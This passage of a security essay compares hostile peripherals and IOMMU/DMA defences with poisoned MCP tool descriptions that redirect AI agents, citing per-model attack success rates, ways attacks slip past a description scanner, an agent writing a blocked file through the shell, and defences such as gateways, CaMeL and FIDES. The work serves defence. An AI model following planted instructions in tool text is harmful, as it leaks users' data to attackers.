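| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4 percent; Opus 4.8, 1.5; Sonnet 5, 1.9; Haiku 4.5, 12.5; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6 percent; V3.2, 44.0 |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1 percent |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4 percent; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1 |
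| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6 percent; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3; Large 3, 43.7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3 percent |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1 percent; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8 percent |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7 percent |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so newer models aren't necessarily safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think these differences come mainly from how much work each company puts into alignment, although their test can't establish that.

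A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model recognised the attack. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9 percent of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6 percent of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The two tests differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that R1 often failed to use the tools at all. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their data can't show whether this explains the low rate.

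The evidence for Claude Opus 4.8 is better, because it explicitly refused in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks against it, the model identified the text as prompt injection but then made the harmful call. A monitor that only checked the model's output for such warnings would have counted those four attacks as failed.

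The available results for models released since then come from other kinds of test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent against Fable 5 and 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a jailbreak is a user's own attempt to get around a model's rules, so resisting one doesn't show that a model will ignore a poisoned description.

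The trend at Anthropic is encouraging, and keyboard drivers offered no such defence. But an attacker who publishes a server gets a new attempt with every user who connects. If a poisoned description worked 0.4 percent of the time, it would still succeed against about 40 of a server's 10,000 users. All 45 scenarios were also based on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data.

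### Scanning descriptions for instructions

Peripherals offered no way to scan their firmware for hostile code, but tool descriptions are readable, and Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner to see how much that helps. It flags a description that contains patterns typical of instructions, contains encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

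The scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, all of them through its check for instruction patterns. The length check caught two of the same scenarios, and the check for encoded text caught none. Some of the scenarios the scanner missed put the hostile text outside the description, such as in a tool's results. Others phrased an order as a statement of policy or wrote it in another language. That last gap is serious because attacks in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66 percent of the time. Text hidden in invisible characters also got past the scanner, but it never worked on the models.

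The scanner also flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2 percent. Six of the nine contained instructions for the model to use a different tool from the same server for some jobs. Such instructions are useful but have much the same form as an attack. At this rate, the scanner would raise three or four false alarms for an application with 50 tools, and users who see that many will probably learn to dismiss them. Such a scanner takes few resources to run and would stop careless attackers, but a careful one can run it on a draft and reword the description until it passes.

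### One tool's text and every other tool

A false USB descriptor can only select a driver that the operating system already has. A drive that registers as a second keyboard does not change what the first keyboard types. A tool description, however, can change how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. For example, the description of Invariant Labs' addition tool changed where the email tool sent its messages.

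Restricting what a hostile tool can do leaves much of the danger in place. In every attack that Wang and colleagues counted as successful, a legitimate tool did the damage and the poisoned tool never ran. They designed the tests this way partly because a host application might restrict what a new, untrusted tool can do. Sandboxing a local server protects the user's files from the server's own code, but it does not stop a model from reading those files with a trusted tool and sending them away with another.

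### Would fixed categories help?

GoodUSB relied on USB's device classes for its checks. Similar classes for tools would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, even if each tool had to declare itself as a calculator, a file reader or a message sender and the host application enforced the limits of that category. Invariant Labs' tool added numbers and needed no access to email, so it would have passed as a calculator. Its category would have limited what the tool did, but the attack depended on what its description said.

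Categories would help more if they replaced the description. The host application could write one description for all calculators, much as one generic driver serves all keyboards, and a server that chose this category could not hide an instruction in its description. This could work well for common functions. But many servers exist because they offer something nobody has standardised, so the system would need a category that allows free text, and attackers would choose that one. GoodUSB had the same problem with vendor-specific interfaces. Results would also remain free text, since a tool that fetches emails has to return what the emails say.

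In a more modest version, host applications would supply their own reviewed descriptions for the most popular servers. Ten listings account for most measured installs, so reviewing a few servers could cover a large share of use. The host applications would need to update the descriptions when the tools changed.

Software could also write the descriptions. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, mentions a method called TRUSTDESC that generates a description from the tool's code and ignores the one the server supplied. This requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server does not have to share. If a language model writes the description, an attacker could try to put instructions for the model in the code's comments.

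Shaikh and Montaruli suggest adding a field to the protocol that marks text as either description or instruction. The field alone would achieve little, because a malicious server would mark its text as description and the model would read it anyway.

Checking the tool call looks more promising than checking the tool's description. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each call with what the user asked for before it runs. If the user typed an email address, for example, the host application could refuse to send the message anywhere else. Ordinary code can make that comparison, so text in a tool description could not override the rule. This check would block the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' experiment and many of the altered values that worked best in MCPTox.

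The rule is harder to apply when the user asks the agent to send a report to whoever leads the project, because the address has to come from another tool and the application can't compare it with anything the user typed. GoodUSB could ask people what they had plugged in because they usually knew, but someone who asks an agent to plan a trip can't list in advance the tool calls the agent will need to make.

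## Direct memory access and the hardware that limits it

A flash drive that registers as a keyboard can do a lot of damage, but only by sending keystrokes through a driver. A device with direct memory access (DMA) can bypass the driver and copy passwords from the computer's memory or overwrite part of the running operating system.

### Why fast devices got direct access

Computer makers gave devices DMA for speed. Without it, the processor has to copy every block of data between the device and memory. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 40-gigabit network card in a data centre can transfer up to 60 million packets a second, which may take around 100 million memory operations a second in each direction. Graphics cards and flash storage also depend on DMA.

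For a long time these devices stayed inside the computer's case, where they now connect through PCI Express (PCIe). Operating systems trusted them, which was reasonable enough because attaching one meant opening the case, and the computer's manufacturer had usually chosen the parts.

FireWire, an early competitor to USB that Apple and Sony used, brought DMA to an external port in the early 2000s. It had no access control. Researchers soon showed that a FireWire device, or another computer connected by cable, could copy a machine's memory and search it for passwords and disk encryption keys.

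Thunderbolt, Intel's later connection, carries PCIe and video over a cable, so a Thunderbolt device is in effect an internal card outside the case. The first two versions used a video socket found mostly on Apple computers. Thunderbolt 3 moved to the USB-C socket, which also charges laptops and carries ordinary USB, so a user can't tell from the plug whether a charger contains a PCIe device.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can normally access memory that ordinary programs can't. With unrestricted DMA, a dock or projector can access it too. Someone who plugs in a borrowed projector for a meeting could therefore be giving it more power over their laptop than most installed programs have.

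Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes the typical "drive-by" attack, in which an attacker plugs in a device while the owner is on a break. The attack takes a few minutes and doesn't require opening the computer. An older Microsoft fix blocked Thunderbolt controllers and the driver for FireWire storage. This stopped the attacks, but it also blocked the owner's own Thunderbolt and FireWire storage devices.

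### How an IOMMU checks a request

An IOMMU sits between devices and memory, and works much like the hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Chip makers designed it mainly so that a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, could use a physical device. Operating system developers later used it to defend against hostile devices.

Before a transfer, the driver sets aside a buffer, an area of memory for the data. The kernel then adds an entry to the IOMMU's table for that device. The entry links an address the device will use to the buffer's real location, and it permits reading, writing or both. The driver gives the device only the first of these addresses. The transfer then proceeds as follows:

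1. The device sends a request containing its own identifier and the address it was given.
2. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the device's table. PCIe allows 65,536 identifiers, although an ordinary computer has only a few dozen devices.
3. The IOMMU looks for an entry that covers the address. If it finds none, or if the entry doesn't permit this kind of access, it blocks the request.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the device's address with the physical address and lets the request through to memory.

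The tables map whole pages, usually 4,096 bytes long, so an address keeps its position within the page. Suppose a device requests address 20,580, which is byte 100 of page 5. If the table links page 5 to physical page 900, the IOMMU converts the address to 3,686,500, which is byte 100 of page 900.

Looking up an entry is slow because each table is a multi-level tree in memory. The IOMMU therefore keeps recent results in a small cache, as *IOTLB-SC* (2022) explains in a study of information leaks through that cache. When the driver finishes with a buffer, the kernel must remove the entry from the table and have the IOMMU clear any cached copy.

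Apple was the first to turn this protection on by default, in macOS 10.8.2 in 2012. Markettos and colleagues credit the change with blocking a large share of DMA attacks. Published attack tools such as Inception and PCILeech scan all of memory for something valuable, so they fail when the IOMMU blocks the scan. Ulf Frisk, who created PCILeech, asked in a 2016 talk, "DMA does not work! what to do?" Many security researchers concluded that the IOMMU had solved the problem of DMA attacks.

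### A working network card with hostile intentions

The older tools sent memory requests without imitating any particular product. Markettos and colleagues wanted to know what a device could do if it also worked properly, so that the operating system would give it access to memory.

The researchers' platform, Thunderclap, used an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured) with a built-in processor. They ran a software model of an Intel network card on it, taken from a program that emulates whole computers. The operating system recognised the card, loaded the ordinary driver and exchanged network traffic with it. The team could then add hostile behaviour to the model. The project's website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*, lists the recommended board at $4,500. The researchers also designed versions to fit inside a dock, a projector and a charger, but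 did not fully engineer them.

The researchers tested nine computers. Only macOS had the IOMMU on by default, and even Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1, which had a formal security certification, left it off. The researchers turned it on for Linux and FreeBSD before attacking them, so both systems did better than they would have with their default settings.

| System | Use of the IOMMU as shipped | What the hostile device could do |
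|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and 10 Pro | None | Read and change all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional security feature | Read and change almost all memory outside a small protected area |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On, with one table for all devices | Read other devices' network traffic; before version 10.12.4, also start programs as administrator |
| FreeBSD | Off; separate tables when on | Take control of what the kernel ran |
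| Linux (Ubuntu, Fedora and Red Hat) | Off; separate tables when on | Read and change some kernel data; on some hardware, reach all memory |

A simple attack was enough against Windows because its only defence, apart from the optional feature in the Enterprise edition, was a prompt asking the user to approve a new Thunderbolt device.

On macOS, all devices shared one table, so memory opened to one was open to the rest. The buffers for network traffic stayed open permanently. The team ran a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic crossing the internet, over the computer's built-in network card. macOS decrypted the traffic inside those buffers, where the hostile card read it.

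The team also used the same buffers to take full control of the machine. Some contained the address of a function that the kernel would call when it finished with the buffer. By changing that address, the hostile card could control which kernel code ran next, which let the team open a command window with administrator rights. The card first had to report the identity of a product on Apple's approved list.

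The clearest evidence that a working device is more dangerous comes from FreeBSD. When the team's board only sent raw memory requests, it could not reach any memory. When it claimed to be a network card but did not behave like one, the driver did not start and the board still could not reach memory. Once it worked as a network card, it received buffers much like those in macOS, and the same kind of attack succeeded. But FreeBSD did not accept Thunderbolt devices plugged in while it was running, so an attacker would need an internal card or a device attached before startup.

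That attack failed on Linux, which kept the function addresses on a different page from the packet data. The researchers couldn't tell whether Linux's developers had done this on purpose. But Linux had a worse weakness in how it handled Address Translation Services (ATS), an optional PCIe feature that lets a device look up addresses in advance, keep the answers in its own cache and mark later requests as already translated. Linux turned ATS on for any device that reported supporting it. The team's card reported support, marked all its requests as translated and reached all of memory.

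The IOMMU could not catch this because it barely checks such requests. On AMD processors, for example, it checks only that the operating system has enabled the feature for that device, according to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025). The attack was severe, but it would not have worked everywhere, since only two of the nine test computers supported ATS. *IOTLB-SC* attributes every earlier IOMMU attack it covers to bad configuration or faulty software rather than to the IOMMU hardware alone.

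### What the vendors repaired

The team began reporting its findings to vendors in 2016. Apple's fix in macOS 10.12.4 scrambled the function addresses with a secret value that devices couldn't read. It also put the settings that the attack had to change where devices couldn't reach them. These changes stopped the hostile card from getting administrator rights, but it could still read other devices' network traffic. Markettos and colleagues preferred the Linux arrangement, which keeps function addresses on a separate page, and suspected that Apple had avoided it because it would have required restructuring Apple's network code.

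Intel contributed changes to Linux 5.0 that turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and disabled ATS. The FreeBSD project replied that its security team did not currently deal with malicious peripherals. According to *Struck by a Thunderbolt*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, one major laptop maker said it wanted to study the problem before adding Thunderbolt to new products.

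These repairs dealt with particular attacks. Two underlying gaps were harder to close because closing them slows the computer down.

### Buffers that share a page

An IOMMU can allow or block a device's access only to whole pages of memory. An ordinary Ethernet packet is at most 1,500 bytes long, while a page usually holds 4,096. If the kernel puts a 1,500-byte buffer in a page and uses the rest for something else, the device can also access the other 2,596 bytes, and can change them if the IOMMU lets it write to that page.

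On a computer running Fedora Linux, the driver for a genuine Intel network card took 2,048-byte buffers, each half a page, from the kernel's general supply of memory. Unrelated parts of the kernel used the other half of each page. One of those halves contained a table of functions for rewriting network addresses, which a hostile card could have altered to send the user's traffic to an attacker.

It is hard to blame the driver's programmers for this. nix (2019) pointed out in *The Thunderclap vulnerabilities*, a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN, that it isn't obvious that asking for 2 kilobytes instead of a full page lets an external device spy on the kernel. Kernel developers had generally assumed that only the kernel could read its own memory.

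Giving every buffer its own page would close the gap, but a 1,500-byte packet would then waste almost two thirds of its page. The IOMMU would also need more entries, and its cache is small. Markettos and colleagues cite one that holds 64 entries. When an entry isn't in the cache, the IOMMU must search the table in memory while the device waits. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* measured throughput drops of up to 20 percent at 200 gigabits per second with the IOMMU's default configuration.

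That study avoided the loss by using much larger pages, so that each cache entry covered more memory. But larger pages are riskier to share, because a device that can reach one buffer on a page can also reach everything else on it.

After Thunderclap, Linux added bounce buffers for untrusted devices. When a driver's buffer fills only part of a page, the kernel copies the data to or from a separate page and gives the device access only to that page. This brings back some of the copying that DMA was meant to avoid. One participant in the LWN discussion called it "an ugly workaround", and another replied that the alternative was to fix every PCIe driver that uses DMA. A Thunderbolt enclosure can hold almost any PCIe card, so an attacker could choose a card whose driver had not been fixed. Copying stops for any driver that switches to whole-page buffers, so developers can improve drivers one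 at a time.

### Access that lasts too long

A device can also keep access to a buffer after the transfer ends. The kernel removes the table entry, but the device can still reach the memory until the IOMMU clears its cached copy of that entry. The kernel may already be using that memory for something else.

*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, by Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, describes how Linux leaves this gap open to save time. Linux collects requests to clear the cache and carries them out together, every 10 milliseconds or after 256 requests. The researchers emulated a computer with a hostile network card and an ordinary storage drive. When the kernel reassigned memory from the card to the drive, the card used its old cached permission to read data from the drive. Some of the leaks came from shared pages, but others came from the delay alone. Because the test was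 run only in emulation, it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed on a real machine.

Clearing a single entry takes several thousand processor cycles because the IOMMU has to fetch the instruction from memory and then clear several internal caches. If each entry took 3,000 cycles, a 3-gigahertz processor core that had to clear a million entries per second would spend all its time waiting. Clearing each entry immediately can cut throughput by as much as 80 percent in demanding workloads, according to earlier research that Markettos and colleagues cite.

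Rajapaksha and colleagues propose adding one bit to every cached entry so that the operating system could disable the entry immediately and postpone the slow step of clearing it. In their emulation, this gave 12.7 percent higher throughput than immediate clearing, with the same protection. The design requires a change to the IOMMU hardware, so existing computers would not benefit.

Faster clearing wouldn't stop a device that fails to report when it has finished. Linux keeps a buffer accessible to the network card until the card reports that it has sent the packet. The Thunderclap card withheld those reports, so it could still read the same pages as the kernel reused other parts of them. Over time, the team saw decrypted VPN traffic there, along with messages between programs that should never have left the computer.

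One design closes both gaps by keeping a fixed set of buffers permanently open to the device and copying data in and out of them. The device can't access any other memory, and the system never has to withdraw access, but the copying again adds overhead. A later version for network traffic reduces that overhead by setting aside memory for each network card in advance.

Markettos and colleagues checked whether such a scheme would suit other devices by recording which memory addresses a network card, a storage controller and a graphics card used. The network card kept reusing a fairly small area of memory, but the other two used a much wider range, so a fix that adds little overhead for networking may add a high overhead for them. Without the copying, a device could also change a packet's source address after the firewall had approved it.

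### Protection in current computers

Microsoft announced Kernel DMA Protection in 2018, for computers sold with Windows 10 version 1803. Older computers that upgraded to that version also needed new firmware from their manufacturer to use it. At first it covered only Thunderbolt devices. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs*, which sets requirements for PC makers, now also includes internal slots that are easy to reach.

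Kernel DMA Protection turns on automatically on computers that support it. If a device's driver can work with the IOMMU, Windows starts the device at once and lets it access only the memory assigned to it. If the driver can't, Windows by default blocks the device until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen. The device then keeps working even if the user locks the screen again.

This default gives up some security to stay compatible with old drivers. It protects an unattended, locked laptop from someone who plugs in a device and leaves. It does much less for a user who plugs in a malicious dock while working, because an attacker can imitate a product with an incompatible driver. Administrators can block all devices with incompatible drivers, including legitimate ones. The feature also doesn't cover FireWire or several older kinds of expansion card.

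Microsoft (2020) presented Kernel DMA Protection as a defence against Thunderspy, an attack on Thunderbolt's own security checks. That is fair, because the IOMMU can still restrict a device that has passed those checks under a false identity. But Microsoft also told Markettos and colleagues that page sharing remained a concern because Windows allocated memory for devices from a general pool. So at launch, the feature gave Windows roughly the protection that Thunderclap had already bypassed on other systems.

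Apple has gone further by giving each component that can use DMA its own IOMMU and tables on Macs with Apple's own processors, according to its *Direct memory access protections for Mac computers*. One device can therefore no longer read memory assigned to another, as the Thunderclap card did. If a device tries to reach memory outside its tables, the Mac deliberately halts. On Intel-based Macs, the IOMMU blocks all DMA from power-on until software has set up the tables.

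### Motherboards that reported protection they lacked

The IOMMU's state at startup matters because a device can use DMA before the operating system has loaded. Earlier researchers altered the IOMMU's tables while the operating system was still preparing them, so the protection started with the attacker's permissions already in place. Windows can't prevent this itself, so Microsoft requires the firmware, which runs first, to block such access and to record in a security chip if the protection is off.

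On 17 December 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) that some firmware reported DMA protection as active without having set up the IOMMU correctly. An attacker with physical access and a PCIe device could read or change memory during early startup and insert code before any Windows defences were running. Microsoft's requirement to record disabled protection is unlikely to help, because the firmware treated the protection as on.

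The flaw affected certain motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. As of 22 December, CERT/CC listed six other companies, including Intel and AMD, as unaffected. The status of 14 more entries, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, was unknown, so the list doesn't show how far the problem extended. The Hacker News (2025) gave the MSI flaw a severity score of 7.0 out of 10, and Gigabyte rated its own at 6.8.

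All four manufacturers had known about the problem since August and were releasing new firmware by December. After installing it, owners of ASUS boards also had to set DMA protection to full in the firmware menu.

Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi found the flaw while working on anti-cheat software at the games company Riot Games. Some players cheat by installing a PCIe card that reads or changes the game's memory without going through Windows. The attacker owns the computer, so the need for physical access offers no protection. Al-Sharifi compared the IOMMU on these boards to a bouncer who appears to be on duty but is asleep. Riot said it would stop some players from starting its game Valorant until they updated their firmware, which gives those players a strong reason to install an update many owners would never have looked for.

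### The data that still gets through

Even an IOMMU without these gaps has to leave some memory open for the device to work. A network card, for example, must write incoming packets to memory that the driver then reads. Markettos and colleagues argue that this permitted channel is the larger problem. An IOMMU limits where a device can read and write, but it can't check whether the data the device writes is safe for the driver to act on.

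They compare the channel to system calls, the requests an ordinary program makes to have the kernel open a file or send data. The processor has kept programs out of kernel memory for decades, yet attackers still took over the kernel by sending it carefully chosen requests. Kernel developers responded by checking every request more strictly, and years of attacks and testing exposed many of the mistakes they had missed.

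Device drivers have had far less of this scrutiny. There are thousands of them, containing millions of lines of code, and their programmers mostly assumed that the hardware would behave correctly. Many drivers also share memory with the device while both are using it, so a value can change after the driver checks it but before the driver acts on it. As with USB, a hostile device can select the weakest driver by reporting an identity that matches it.

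Some protections designed for system calls can help, but only if drivers don't undermine them. For example, macOS places the kernel at a random position in memory so that attackers can't predict where its code is. Thunderclap found that Apple's own USB and storage drivers left kernel addresses in pages that every device could read, which let the hostile card work out the kernel's position. The paper therefore recommends opening as little memory as possible to each device and withdrawing access before the operating system uses the data. It also recommends that driver developers treat everything a device writes as potentially hostile, which would mean revising a lot of code that works well with trustworthy hardware.

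## Isolating tools from an agent's data and from each other

Both the machine an AI agent runs on and the agent's context window need a barrier like the one an IOMMU puts between devices and memory. Ordinary security software can put one around the machine, including its files, network connections and stored passwords. The context window is harder to divide because most agents use a single one for all their tools.

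### Inspecting the traffic at one point

Cinch, which Angel, Wahby and colleagues described in *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (2016), combines an IOMMU with a check on the data that still gets through. It treats USB devices like untrusted computers on a network. The IOMMU confines the USB host controller to the memory of a separate virtual machine, so devices can't reach the main system directly. That virtual machine forwards their traffic to a gateway, which can drop or rewrite messages before the main system's drivers receive them.

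Cinch's gateway can compare traffic with known attacks, check that it follows the USB specification, or block some of a device's functions. Checking against the specification is worthwhile because more than half of the publicly catalogued flaws in USB drivers came from mishandling messages that violated it. A device could still exploit a driver bug with messages that follow the specification. Cinch added less than 3 milliseconds of delay, but it cut the top speed of USB 3 transfers by 38 percent, from 3.4 to 2.1 gigabits per second.

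MCP gateways apply the same idea to agents. A gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers and offers all their tools through one connection. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways. Those that merge all the tools into one list prefix each tool's name with its server's name, so a malicious server can't displace another server's tool by using the same tool name. Gateways can also filter what passes through them, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends using them to keep secrets out of tool calls and remove injected instructions from responses.

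Removing instructions is the hard part because ordinary language, unlike USB, has no specification to check messages against. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a prompt injection inside a tool's response is well-formed data. A gateway can check the agent's calls more reliably than it can check text. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that the gateway should examine the operation that would actually run, who requested it and which resource it would affect.

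Progent, a research system, enforces permission rules on each tool call. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks while attackers plant text in the data. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3 percent of tasks with Progent and 79.4 percent without it. But the same study showed that a rule allowing messages to a destination can also let through messages that contain secrets.

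### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox protects the machine roughly as an IOMMU protects memory. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends running every server in a virtual machine or a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files. The server can write only to chosen folders and connect only to approved addresses, and it receives none of the machine's passwords. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a stricter sandbox that gives a server one data folder and blocks or controls its network access by default. Many existing servers aren't compatible with it and need a conventional sandbox.

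Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails and post tomorrow's forecast on a club's public web page. The agent has a mail reader, a weather server and a web-posting tool, each in its own sandbox. The mail reader can contact only the mail provider, the weather server only its forecast source, and the posting tool only the club's website. The weather server returns the forecast with an instruction for the model to post the emails too.

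The sandboxes don't stop this, because the emails are already in the context window and the model can copy them into its call to the posting tool. That tool then publishes them on the one site it is allowed to contact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same problem with outgoing mail, where a sandbox that lets an agent send email also lets it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

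A sandbox around the whole agent has this weakness too, since it confines the agent from outside but doesn't separate anything within it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with operating systems, treating tool servers as device drivers. Of 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks, it found that agents lacked 65, mostly protections. It also tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command shell, because the check was part of the file tool.

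*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four personal assistant agents, all of which put trusted and untrusted data in the same context. Similarly, macOS used one IOMMU table for all devices.

Hostile text can also reach the model through a server that isn't malicious. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3 percent of the tools it examined passed outside data to the model without cleaning it. A harmless mail reader will therefore deliver an attacker's email intact. The host application is the natural place for a defence because it assembles the context. Yet *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that most existing MCP defences focus on individual tools and leave the host application weakly protected.

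### A separate context for each tool

The most direct remedy is to stop sharing the context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app (a tool and its description) its own copy of the language model, its own memory and its own process. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which apps the request needs and passes each app only the data for its part. Apps that have to cooperate exchange messages in a fixed format through the hub, with the user's consent. Ordinary code carries these messages, so injected text can't redirect them.

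In the example, the weather server's model has not received the emails. It could request them from the hub, but the hub would first ask for the user's consent. The hub would also warn the user, because its plan for the task did not include giving emails to the weather server. The forecast can reach the posting tool, but this also requires the user's consent.

The team tested 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or steal data. Against a version without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent led to a permission request, always with a warning. The team did not measure how users responded, so the success rate with isolation could be anywhere from zero to 7.6 percent.

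The isolated and non-isolated versions both gave the right final answer in 95 percent of the tests that required apps to cooperate. IsolateGPT added less than 30 percent to the running time for three quarters of all queries. But it is not designed to protect an app from its own data, so a hostile email can still take over the mail reader's model, although the user must confirm any irreversible action, such as sending a message.

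### Planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets tools work together without showing their results to the model that plans the work. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes how CaMeL does this. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and how it may be used. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, it uses a quarantined model that can't choose or call tools.

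In the example, the program would read the emails, summarise them for the user, fetch the forecast and post it. The weather server's text can't add a step that posts the emails, but it can still change what appears on the club's page, because the program posts whatever forecast the server returns.

The drawback is that some tasks can't be written as a program in advance. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever the club secretary requested in the latest email, the steps depend on text the planner isn't allowed to read.

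Published results for CaMeL differ widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much lower figure from running an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark.

| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 97 |
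|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

*AgentSys* (2026) also found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30 percent of tasks. That test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and CaMeL demands more of a model than an ordinary agent does, because its planner has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it, while an ordinary agent can look at the result first.

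MCP servers often don't describe their results in enough detail for this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description to get reasonable performance. According to the paper, the original CaMeL tests did the same. Each tool needs this work only once, but somebody has to do it for every server an agent might use. The zero in the table is therefore well supported, but the number of completed tasks depends heavily on the model and on how well the tools are documented.

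### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

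Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Tracking untrusted data through a language model is difficult because nobody can tell which words in the model's context influenced its answer. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, FIDES has to treat everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted. To avoid this, it stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a restricted form, such as a single yes or no, which leaves very little room for a hidden instruction.

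In the example, the planner would post a variable containing the forecast without reading the weather server's text. The rule can require the choice of web page to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text as the content. The emails can't be posted to the page because their labels allow only their senders and recipients to read them. If the user wanted a notice only if rain was forecast, the quarantined model could check the forecast for rain and the planner would act on its answer.

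Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo. With no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o and 21 succeeded against FIDES, which hid much of the hostile text in variables. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. This is partly because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance where an attack would come from.

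The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four types fell from 84 percent to 42 percent with checks alone and to 50 percent with FIDES. Some of these failures were intended, since many of the banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, so part of the loss should shrink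 as models improve.

Isolation can also greatly increase the amount of text a model processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared defences on 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer desktop. The undefended agent processed 1.8 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with just under 3 million for CaMeL and almost 52 million for FIDES, which Costa and colleagues had not tried to make efficient.

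According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), MCP has no field in which a server can specify how sensitive the data it handles may be. Whoever runs the host application has to supply the sensitivity labels.

### Permissions that only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces general labels with a list, called a budget, of the places where each piece of data may still go. The budget is meant to address cases where an agent passes a permission check at every step but still causes harm, for example by reading a salary file, summarising it and emailing the summary to outsiders.

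When a tool combines several inputs, the budget of its output contains only the destinations that every input allows and that the tool's own limit allows. For a tool *t* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and output *y*, the rule is:

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

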